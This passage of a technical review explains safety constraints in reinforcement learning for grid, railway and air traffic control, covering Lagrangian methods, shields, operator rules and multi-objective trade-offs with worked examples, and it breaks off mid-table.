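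The designer still has to decide how to measure violations of a limit. In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues count each overloaded line as 1, whether it carries 101% or 150% of its limit, so one line at 150% counts for less than two at 101%. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, instead adds up the megawatts above each line's capacity.

### Every step, in total, or with a given probability

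*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) groups safety limits by the period over which they apply. In the table, *h* measures the breach of a limit at one step. The sector example is invented.

| The limit holds | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | $h(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ for all *t* | Railway: a train never enters an occupied section of track |
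| On the expected total | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t h(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$ | Grid: lines are overloaded for at most 50 steps a month on average |
| With a given probability | $\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_t h(s_t,a_t) \le d\right] \ge \zeta$ | Air traffic: on at least 95% of days, a sector exceeds its capacity for no more than five minutes |

*Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) lists section occupancy and headway (the minimum time between trains on the same track) among the standard constraints in train scheduling.

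A limit on the expected total permits very bad days. A grid with no overloads on 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth averages 10 a day, which satisfies a limit of 10. The probability version in the table has a similar gap because it sets no ceiling for the other 5% of days. Such limits suit things that accumulate, like wear on equipment or a controller's workload. According to Su and colleagues, most limits on a power grid must hold at every instant, but some researchers still rewrite them as totals because the algorithms handle totals more easily. Many also discount the costs, so an overload tomorrow counts for much less than one now.

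If a cost can never be negative, its expected total is zero only if the cost is zero at every step, apart from events of probability zero. A designer can therefore express "never" by setting the threshold on the expected total to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers methods for inferring constraints from behaviour, calls a constraint soft if its threshold is above the lowest possible cost, and hard otherwise. Su and colleagues also consider the training method, and class a voltage limit as soft if the method only encourages the agent to respect it. A limit whose threshold makes it hard can therefore still count as soft because of how the agent is trained.

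### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train an agent on a CMDP is to give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and combine everything in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

The thresholds $d_i$ don't depend on the policy. While the multipliers stay fixed, the agent is therefore maximising an ordinary reward with a penalty for each cost:

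$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda_1 c_1 - \lambda_2 c_2 - \dots - \lambda_m c_m$$

This is a weighted sum again, except that the algorithm sets the weights. Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average of each cost, $\hat{J}_{c_i}$.
2. Raise the multiplier if the average is above the threshold and lower it if the average is below: $\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(\hat{J}_{c_i} - d_i)\right)$, where η is a step size.
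3. Improve the policy for the reward $R_\lambda$ with the new multipliers.

Suppose the limit is 10 overloads per episode, η is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0. If the first batch averages 30 overloads, the multiplier rises to 0.05 × 20 = 1, so each overload reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit. If the second batch averages 14, the multiplier rises to 1.2, and if the third averages 6, it falls back to 1.0. If the agent would stay within the limit without a penalty, the multiplier falls to 0 and the constraint has no further effect on training. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the constraint. A high final value means the agent gives up a lot of reward to respect the limit.

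The multiplier responds to accumulated violations, so it tends to overshoot and oscillate. One remedy, borrowed from industrial control, adds terms for the size of the latest violation and for its trend. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the basic update, a version with the term for the latest violation, and a fixed multiplier chosen from a sweep of 25 values. The comparison covered 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks, and no method was best on all of them. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit on average, at 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8.

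Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average and still produce individual policies that broke it. This matters because a network operator would install one policy, not the average of ten. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that must hold. Their evidence comes only from robots, and they encourage similar tests in operational control.

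### A limit that no fixed weight can express

Suppose an agent controlling a grid repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A runs a line above its rating, which saves one unit of redispatch and earns a reward of 1 but counts as one overload. Action B pays for redispatch, which earns 0 and causes no overload. The agent may average no more than 0.4 overloads per choice.

If the agent takes A with probability *p*, both its average reward and its average cost are *p*. The best policy therefore takes A 40% of the time. With a fixed penalty weight λ, the agent instead maximises

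$$p - \lambda p = (1-\lambda)\,p$$

| Penalty weight | What the agent does | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Anything, because all mixtures score 0 | *p* | *p* |
| Above 1 | Always B | 0 | 0 |

No weight makes the agent choose the 40% mixture over all others. If the weight is below 1, the agent exceeds the limit by 0.6, and if it is above 1, the agent gets no reward.

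This may seem to contradict a well-known theorem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the Lagrangian can recover the best return achievable under the constraints. For each value of the multipliers, take the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, and then find the multipliers that make this number smallest. The result equals the return of the best policy that meets the limits. In the two-action example, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

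$$\max_p\,\left[(1-\lambda)\,p + 0.4\lambda\right]$$

which is 1 for λ = 0, 0.7 for λ = 0.5, 0.4 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 2. The minimum is 0.4, exactly what the best mixture earns. The theorem gives the right return and the right multiplier, λ = 1, but at that multiplier every policy scores the same.

The reason, given in the proof, is that for any two policies there is a third whose long-run use of states and actions lies between theirs. So if we plot the return of every policy against its cost, the upper edge of the plot has no dents. A fixed weight corresponds to a straight line that touches this edge. Where the edge curves, the line touches it at one point, which gives one combination of return and cost. In the example, the edge is a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the line for λ = 1 touches all of it.

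The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin (Slater's condition). Paternain and colleagues also showed that a sufficiently flexible neural network loses very little compared with the ideal policy. But the result applies to one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the two numbers differ because the limit has to hold for a range of probabilities. A grid company is in this position if it wants its overload limit to hold whatever next winter's outage rate turns out to be.

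The changing multiplier of the Lagrangian method doesn't remove the difficulty. With η = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.06 at each update while the agent takes A and falls by 0.04 while it takes B. It passes 1 at the 17th update and then moves back and forth around 1, with the agent taking A in about 40% of updates. Averaged over training, the cost is right. But a developer who stops training and saves the policy gets either "always A" or "always B". (A real neural network changes gradually and passes through mixtures on the way, but training has no reason to settle on one.)

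Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The best policy picks either available move with probability one half. With fixed weights, the agent stays in one region forever, spends less than the required time in at least one of the two regions, or gets the same reward from every policy.

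Their solution is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of the multipliers. In operation, the program keeps updating them from the costs that occur, and the agent changes its behaviour to match. In the two-action example, it would take A while the multiplier is below 1 and B while it is above. The multiplier records how far the accumulated cost has exceeded its limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, if some policy meets all the limits with room to spare, the long-run averages meet them with probability one. The return falls short of the best possible by at most a margin that shrinks with the step size. They tested the method on a patrol of four regions with required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

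The running count is also easier for operators to accept than random choice. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a CMDP may have to be random, and a dispatcher might reasonably object to a system that handles the same situation differently on two days for no reason. With the multiplier in the state, the dispatcher can see that the system acted differently on the second day because the allowance was already used up. On a large network, avoiding randomness probably loses little anyway, because the agent can take A in some situations and B in others.

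The proof covers averages over unlimited time, so the agent may exceed the limit for a while and make up for it later. That is tolerable for wear on a transformer but not for the distance between two aircraft. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter earlier method, which also tracks the accumulated cost but sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance is used up. The 2026 method uses bounded penalties instead, which make it possible to prove how much reward the agent loses while learning and how far it exceeds the limit.

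If the limit in the two-action example is 0, the only permitted policy is "always B". Any fixed penalty weight above 1 produces it, and no mixture is needed. In the previous section's blackout example, the corresponding threshold was a penalty of 100,000. The Lagrangian method is therefore less useful for a limit that must never be broken than for a budget. It searches for a large enough penalty automatically, but a large enough fixed penalty would also work.

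The automatic search also works badly when the limit is zero. A cost can't fall below 0, so the multiplier in the basic update can never decrease, and every accident during exploration raises it permanently. No policy can keep the cost strictly below zero, so the conditions of both proofs fail. If the unwanted event is rare, the agent has the same problem as with a fixed penalty. If 1,000 training episodes pass without a blackout, the measured cost is 0 and the multiplier never changes.

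### Constrained agents on a simulated grid

RL2Grid includes versions of its topology tasks that each have one of two constraints. Marchesini and colleagues chose these constraints to reflect the main ways a grid fails.

- **Lost load or islanding.** The cost is 1 at a step where generation doesn't meet demand, plus 1 if part of the grid has become disconnected from the rest. The threshold is 0.
- **Line overloads.** The cost at each step is the number of overloaded lines plus the number of lines that the simulator has disconnected because of overloads. The total over the episode must stay below a fixed threshold. (The main text sets the first threshold to 0. The appendix gives the values 0 and 50 but assigns the 0 to overloads, apparently by mistake, since the team's later paper has 50 for overloads.)

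The first constraint in effect requires the agent to survive the whole month every time, because lost load or islanding ends the episode. Under the second, a line that stays disconnected counts again at every step. As the formula is written, a single line that is out for 50 steps, or just over four hours, uses up the month's allowance.

Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. On the 14-substation grid with 50 available topology actions, the constrained agents controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded the thresholds, and had more severe overloads than agents trained without any constraint. The researchers suggest that the constrained agents never learned to operate the grid well because their task is harder to optimise.

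This explanation is plausible because caution alone doesn't prevent overloads. A robot that stands still touches nothing, but on a grid, demand changes and lines go out of service whether or not the agent acts. An agent needs skill to keep lines within their limits, and a heavy penalty early in training can make that skill harder to learn. However, the team didn't test this explanation. The experiment is also limited evidence about constraints in general, since it covers one constrained algorithm on one grid, with five runs per method and at most 48 hours of computing for each.

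In a follow-up, *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same grid divided among three agents. They also trained single agents that see the whole grid. The table gives the average share of an episode that the grid survived, on two years of test data.

| Training | Three agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.79 | 0.38 |
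| With the constraint on lost load and islanding | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| With the constraint on overloads | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| No action at all | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The best constrained agents did about as well as a controller that never acts. According to the team, these agents tended to settle on a single change to the topology. Unlike RL2Grid, the follow-up describes the agents' record of staying within the limits as "promising".

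That record may be misleading. An agent that survives 4% of a month operates the grid for about 27 hours, which leaves little time to use up a monthly allowance of overloads. The penalty could even give the agent an incentive to cause an early blackout again, because a high multiplier makes the reward negative at every step with an overload. A constraint on lost load discourages this because a blackout violates it. Such an incentive would be consistent with the lower survival under the overload constraint, although the team doesn't examine the possibility. A designer could remove the incentive by penalizing the remaining steps of a failed episode at the full rate, or by limiting overloads per hour of operation.

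There is little evidence that other constrained methods do better on these networks. *PowerZooJax* has a task in which one agent schedules 54 generators on a grid with 186 lines, in 48 half-hour steps. It reports line overloads and shortfalls in reserve capacity as separate costs, so a designer can set a limit for each. According to its description, reserve shortfalls are rare and come in bursts, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions caused them. *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition* (2025) names scale and constraint satisfaction as the two main challenges for learning-based train scheduling. Its method combines learning with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan using a model of the railway.

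An air traffic control study may include formal constraints but still leave the most important safety limit in the reward. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* constrains only how the aircraft can move and which flight levels it may use. It handles loss of separation, which a controller must prevent, as a penalty of 0.5 in the reward.

Su and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods can encourage an agent to respect a limit but can't guarantee it. For hard limits, they point to methods that correct or block actions, such as shields. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses a shield on Grid2Op and argues that a grid controller gains more from its architecture than from increasingly complex rewards.

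### When every option breaks a limit

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) assumes that at least one policy meets all the limits. On a real network, two outages within an hour can leave the operator with no way to meet them all.

Breaking a safety limit can become unavoidable well before it happens. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a state infeasible if the controller can no longer satisfy the constraint it plans with, and illustrates this with emergency braking. Suppose a train needs 900 metres to stop and an occupied section begins 600 metres ahead. The train hasn't entered the section yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A constraint that covers only the next step would detect the problem too late. The designer has to constrain the train's speed and its distance from the occupied section together, so that it always has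 room to brake.

If the limits do conflict, how often the agent breaches each one under the Lagrangian method is an accident of how the designer measures the breaches. Suppose a storm leaves an agent with two options, to overload one line or to disconnect 50 megawatts of customers, and both limits are zero. The agent takes the option with the smaller penalty, which raises that option's multiplier until the other option has the smaller penalty. If each breach counts as 1 and both multipliers start at 0 with the same step size, the agent ends up alternating between the two. If the designer instead measures lost load in megawatts, the agent overloads the line about 2,500 times for each time it disconnects customers, because lost load is 50 times as large in the penalty and its multiplier also grows 50 times as fast.

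Both multipliers also keep growing, until money and delay no longer influence the agent. Developers therefore often cap them, as *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) does in a method for controlling grid batteries. Once two multipliers reach the same cap, the penalty becomes an ordinary weighted sum with equal weights. In the example with megawatts, the agent would then overload the line every time.

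Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) handles a single limit more sensibly. Before each update, it checks whether the new policy is likely to meet the limit. If no policy close to the current one is likely to, the update ignores the reward and only reduces the constraint cost, according to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which tests CPO on military missions. With several limits, however, someone still has to decide which limit matters most.

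One way to handle the limits is to rank them by priority. The agent compares its options on the highest-ranked limit first, moves to the next limit only if there is a tie, and considers the reward only if the options tie on every limit. The alternative is to make the limits soft, so that the agent may break them for a fixed penalty per unit of violation. The table shows both methods applied to an invented grid emergency, with penalties of 10 per megawatt of lost load and 30 per overloaded step.

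| Option | Lost load | Overloaded steps | Redispatch cost | Total with soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect some customers | 20 MW | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Tolerate the overload | 0 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Redispatch | 0 | 1 | 40 | 70 |

If lost load is ranked first and overloads second, the agent redispatches, and would do so even at a cost of 4,000. With soft limits, it allows the overload to save 10 units.

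The ordering is closer to what people mean by a safety limit, since no saving can justify a breach. But tiny differences in the top objective then decide everything, because a neural network's estimates almost never tie exactly. If the network predicts a loss of 0.0010 megawatts for one option and 0.0011 for another, the agent picks the first even if it overloads ten lines. The designer can treat differences below, say, 1 megawatt as ties, but setting that tolerance again means judging how much of one objective to risk for another. Soft limits avoid such abrupt switches and work with ordinary training algorithms, but they bring back the exchange rate between safety and savings that constraints were supposed to remove, so a large enough saving can again justify a breach.

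Operators' rules often include exceptions to safety limits, as the EU's N-1 criterion does. A designer can copy these exceptions by setting the constraint cost to zero where they apply. This reduces the number of conflicts without requiring the designer to choose weights for trading violations off against other goals.

Such a choice arises less often on railways than in power grids or air traffic. Stopping every train causes delay but nearly always keeps trains off occupied track, so an ordering that puts signalling first usually leaves a safe option. Grids and airspace have no comparable fallback. Aircraft can't stop, and one that turns away from a neighbour may come too close to another. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) studies this problem with simulated air taxis. In one scenario, eight routes merge into a single corridor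 towards San Francisco, and in another, two busy corridors cross. Vehicles using its method kept farther apart in advance, which made conflicts between limits less likely, and they resolved the merge more efficiently than vehicles using the comparison methods. The comparison used 25 random episodes per scenario for each method, enough to show a change in spacing but far too few to measure the risk of a collision.

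## Enforcing safety rules outside the reward

A penalty or a constraint influences what an agent learns, but neither can stop a trained agent from choosing a forbidden action. Engineers can put that job into separate software between the agent and the network. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. Designers now use three devices of this kind:

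- **Action masking** removes forbidden actions from the agent's list before it chooses.
- A **shield** that replaces actions lets the agent choose, simulates the result, and substitutes another action if the result is unsafe.
- **Operator rules** decide when the agent may act at all.

The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also treats masking as a kind of shield, and argues that any shield can simplify the reward because the agent doesn't have to learn what the shield enforces. On a power grid, the reward could then cover redispatch costs and the operator's workload, and the designer wouldn't have to set a penalty for blackouts.

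### One decision through a shield

This invented example returns to the line at 108% of its limit. The agent has four options, and its policy gives each a probability. The third column shows what a simulator predicts for five minutes later.

| Action | Agent's probability | Highest load on any line | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a substation | 60% | 104% | No |
| Move a line to another busbar | 25% | 97% | Yes |
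| Redispatch | 10% | 91% | Yes |
| Do nothing | 5% | 109% | No |

A shield that replaces actions would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes splitting the substation.
2. The shield copies the present state of the grid into the simulator, applies the split, and calculates the power flows from the forecasts for demand and wind.
3. The overloaded line falls to 88%, but its neighbour rises to 104%, so the shield rejects the split.
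4. The shield tests the agent's next preference, moving a line to another busbar. The highest load is 97%, and the shield carries out this action.

With masking, the program simulates all four actions first. It then sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes. If *m*(*s*, *a*) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, the new policy is

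$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,m(s,a')}$$

The agent now moves the line with probability 0.25 / 0.35, or 71%, and redispatches with probability 29%.

Masking takes more simulation per decision, but the agent always carries out the action it chose. Replacement complicates training, because the agent proposes one action and receives the reward for another. The survey recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) limits this advice to algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from their own policy's choices, must record the action the agent proposed.

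### Rules for when the agent may act

RL2Grid, a set of grid tasks, includes two rules that Marchesini and colleagues developed with grid operators. Under the idle rule, the agent chooses an action only when a line exceeds 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses the same threshold, but when no line exceeds it, the rule restores the original topology one substation per step, starting with the substation that has changed most. Operators usually prefer the original topology, and an agent with thousands of possible actions struggles to learn to return to it. A designer could instead add a reward penalty for distance from the original topology, but would then have to choose the penalty's weight.

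The table gives the average share of a month that agents trained with PPO kept the grid running, with 50 topology actions available.

| Grid | No rule | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, with maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and sudden outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, sudden outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

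The idle rule nearly solves the task on the smallest grid, and Marchesini and colleagues conclude from that grid that staying idle works better than restoring the topology. On the three larger grids, however, the recovery rule, which restores the topology, did better with every algorithm they tested. This may be because a topology change that relieved one overload is a poor starting point for handling the next. On the hardest grid, the recovery rule multiplies survival time by seven, but the grid still fails after about eight days on average.

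The rules probably help because most of the roughly 8,000 steps in a month need no action. Without a rule, the agent has to learn to leave the grid alone at each of those steps, and any action it tries can cause trouble. The agents with rules also trained for considerably fewer steps, because checking the rules took part of the 48 hours of computing time.

Neither rule forbids a dangerous action once a line passes 95%, and the idle rule can prevent a necessary one. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60% of their limit. If one fails, the other must carry 120%. The grid violates the N-1 criterion, but both lines are below 95%, so the idle rule keeps the agent from acting. A designer could let the agent act whenever a simulated outage would overload a line. On the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines, that would take 186 extra power-flow calculations per step.

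### A shielded agent under line outages

Malik tested a shield on Grid2Op together with a two-level controller, in which a high-level policy proposes topology changes and a lower level checks them and carries them out. The agent could do nothing or disconnect a single line. The simulator's reward penalised overloads and grid collapse and encouraged the agent to last until the end of the episode. Because this reward still contained the main safety terms, the study doesn't test whether a shield allows a simpler reward.

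The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if any line would exceed the limit. Malik gives this limit as 100% in one place and 98% in another. In the main text, Malik describes a search for the safe action closest to the rejected one, but according to the appendix, the controller did nothing instead.

All agents trained on the 14-substation grid. In ordinary conditions there, the plain agent survived an average of 164 of 200 steps, and the same kind of agent with a shield survived 188. An agent taking random actions behind a shield survived 102, so the shield couldn't replace a competent policy. Malik then forced a line out of service, and also moved the agents to a larger grid without retraining them.

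| Test | Controller | Steps survived, of 200 | Average peak load | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, forced outage | Plain agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Plain agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two levels with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain agent | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield without two levels | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two levels without shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
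| | Two levels with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the plain agent's survival. But lines reached 114% of their limits on average, and the shield was meant to keep them below 100%. The outage itself can overload a line. If the shield then rejects a bad action and does nothing, the overload remains, and disconnecting another line will seldom relieve it.

In this test, the best controller hardly needed its shield, which blocked one action every four episodes. There is no result for the two-level controller without a shield under forced outages, so the shield's share of the improvement is unknown.

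The transfer results are weaker than they look. Malik writes that plain agents also failed on the larger grid, but the plain agent in the table survived all 200 steps, with a peak load only one percentage point above the best controller's. At the usual five minutes per step, 200 steps last less than 17 hours. Malik describes the grid as having 118 buses, but its 59 lines and 37 loads match RL2Grid's 36-substation grid. On another unseen grid, which Malik doesn't identify, the two-level controller survived 190 steps, with no other controller for comparison.

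These results support only part of Malik's claim that architecture matters more than elaborate rewards. Adding a shield and a second level clearly helped on one small grid under stress, but the study never varied the reward, so it can't show that better reward design would have helped less.

### Relays, interlocking and collision avoidance

Power grids, railways and aircraft already have protection that works the same way regardless of who or what controls them. On a grid, a protective relay detects a fault and sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, as Plant Services' *Don't fade to black* explains. This protects equipment, but disconnecting a line can start a cascade of failures that interrupts the supply.

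Protection can also act by mistake. In slides on past blackouts, Dagle lists generators at the McNary power station that disconnected because of an error in their protection. After the North American blackout of 2003, investigators found that relays could disconnect lines when they detected short circuits that didn't exist, according to Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*. A shield for a grid agent therefore has to intervene early enough that nothing triggers the relays.

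Railway protection is closer to a shield. Interlocking sets the switches for a train's route and protects the train from side collisions, while train control brakes a train that goes too fast. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Advanced Protection System* describes a planned German design in which an AI traffic manager chooses timetables and routes and requests permission for each movement. A separate system, built to the highest safety integrity level (SIL 4), sets the switches and authorises the train to move only after checking that its path can't overlap with another train's. The system was still in its concept phase in 2025 (Kretzschmar and Reiter, 2025). Deutsche Bahn aims to have an approved version on one route by the early 2030s.

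This design can refuse a request without finding a better one, because a stationary train is usually safe. The safety system doesn't depend on the traffic manager's reward or policy, so it can also work with a conventional traffic manager. It leaves deadlocks to the traffic manager, since two trains facing each other on a single track don't overlap.

Aircraft carry a collision avoidance system (ACAS) that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. The US aviation regulator describes it as a last resort that acts only if the controller and the ground-based warning systems fail (FAA, 2022). ACAS doesn't take into account the controller's clearances or the required separation distances, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, and it can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. An agent could so break the 5-nautical-mile separation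 limit many times without triggering an ACAS alert. To enforce that limit, a shield would have to check each instruction before the controller or the agent sends it.

### Errors in the model and a short look-ahead

Unlike a relay, which reacts to measurements, a shield relies on a prediction. If demand in the worked example is 5% higher than forecast and line loads rise in proportion, the action the shield approved at 97% produces a load of 102%. Real grids have also behaved differently from their models. Dagle notes that other generators responded less than planners had assumed in the blackout involving McNary, and shows that a simulation failed to reproduce the measurements. Malik's tests provide little evidence about this risk, because the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that determined the outcome.

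A lower limit, such as 90%, leaves room for errors, but it also blocks actions that would have been safe. It is harder to set a margin for a probability. As in the earlier blackout example, a rare disaster may never appear in 1,000 simulations. The best single estimate of its risk is then zero, and a shield built on that estimate will allow an action that could cause the disaster.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the shield a range for each probability and have it assume the worst value in that range. They proved that, if the ranges contain the true values, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates could violate the safety requirement. The method needs a lot of data, since ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 again takes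 about 30,000 simulations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive, but the agent then has to explore actions whose safety is still uncertain.

Small permitted risks can also add up. If a shield allows each action with a risk below 0.1%, 288 such actions in a day can give a total risk of up to 25%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this with a risk budget. The shield tracks how much of the budget remains and allows only choices that keep the expected risk within that amount.

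A shield that checks only one step ahead can also allow an action that leads to an overload later. In the example, moving the line to another busbar leaves the highest load at 97% and starts a waiting period at that substation. If demand then grows by 6%, the load reaches 103%, and the agent may have no remedy left. Redispatch would have kept the load below 97%, but the shield allowed both actions because neither broke a limit within five minutes.

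The survey describes a complete solution in which a program starts with all unsafe states and marks as dangerous every state from which no action is guaranteed to avoid an unsafe one. It then treats the marked states as unsafe too and repeats the step until it finds no more. From any remaining state, the agent can stay safe indefinitely.

According to the survey, current methods can handle billions of states. A grid with 186 lines has about 10<sup>56</sup> combinations of lines in and out of service, before counting demand or substation topology. Designers can shrink the problem by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, but on a transmission grid almost every line affects the others. Simulating further ahead also takes much more computation. The largest action set for the 36-substation grid has 66,978 topology actions, which makes about 4.5 billion two-action sequences.

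If every available action breaks a limit, a shield has no safe action to select. The survey suggests lowering the safety requirement, taking the least risky action or using a fixed fallback, such as landing a drone. Grids have no such fallback, so the designer has to rank the violations in advance, as with conflicting constraints.

### Choosing among safe actions

A shield permits a load of 97% as well as one of 91%, and it doesn't weigh the extra spare capacity against the cost of redispatch. That trade-off still depends on the reward, so the designer still has to set weights for cost, delay or workload, but no longer has to set a penalty for disaster.

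One response is to rank actions by predicted line load in addition to checking their safety. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict the highest line load after each action. Their agent acts only when a line's load exceeds a set threshold. It considers only the actions with the lowest predicted loads and combines this ranking with its own preferences. On five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps each, the agent lasted an average of 1,774 steps on the 36-substation grid, against 1,391 for plain PPO. On the 118-substation grid, it averaged 435 steps against PPO's 113, though a specialised controller reached 718.

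The predictions took 0.9 milliseconds per step on the 36-substation grid, compared with 184 milliseconds for a controller that simulated every action. Both are fast enough for five-minute decisions on a grid of this size, but the difference matters over millions of training steps. The ranking covers only overloads, so if the designer gives it too much influence, it favours cautious actions like redispatch whatever they cost. The designer therefore also has to choose how much weight to give the ranking.

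Replacing unsafe actions can also hide the differences between them. Suppose a shield limits a battery to 40 megawatts. Whether the agent requests 50 or 200, the battery delivers 40 and the reward is the same, so the agent gets no signal that 50 was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which in earlier studies often worked better than a fixed penalty or none. This puts a safety-related term back into the reward, and a badly chosen weight on it slows learning or distorts the agent's choices, but the shield still blocks unsafe actions.

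### Reliance on the shield

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action may not learn to avoid it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a version of the computer game Snake. When the agents ran without a shield after training, the one that had trained without a shield outperformed all those that had trained with one. It still did better when the shielded agents received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

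However, training without a shield is an unreliable alternative. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an unshielded agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. The agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

*Safety Filtering While Training* responds more directly that reliance on the shield does no harm if the shield stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, keeping it on doesn't reduce long-run performance either. The paper's perfect filter changes an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may become unavoidable. It leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, so the agent can still find the best safe policy, provided the same filter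 stays in place after training.

The proof requires a set of states in which the controller can rule out failure. A power grid may have no such states, because enough simultaneous outages will cut off supply whatever the controller does. Filtering actions with a one-step simulation is also imperfect. Oh and colleagues confirmed their result on simulated robots, with no safety violations during training.

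Shields also fail for ordinary reasons, such as missing measurements or a simulator that doesn't finish in time. A control room can then block the agent and return control to the operator. If the agent must be able to continue alone, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) suggests withdrawing the shield gradually during training, because agents that lost it all at once had come to rely on it too heavily. The agent then makes its mistakes in the simulator, but it no longer has the shield's guarantee when it runs alone.

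## Offering operators a set of trade-offs

An agent that a shield restricts to safe actions must still choose among them, and the best choice depends on how much switching or money a lower line load is worth. With fixed weights, the designer decides this before training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program finds several policies or plans that balance the objectives differently, and an operator picks one once the situation is known.

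### Three plans for tomorrow

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each objective has its own reward, so the agent receives a list of numbers (a vector) after each action. The expected return is also a vector, with one entry per objective:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\big(r_1(s_t,a_t),\dots,r_n(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

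The same definitions apply to plans. Suppose a grid operator has three plans for tomorrow, each setting the topology for every hour. The operator wants few switchings and a low N-1 load, meaning the highest load on any line after any single outage. Each of the last three columns adds the two objectives together, using a different weight per switching. Lower values are better.

| Plan | Switchings | N-1 load (%) | Sum at 5 per switching | Sum at 8 | Sum at 11 |
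|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
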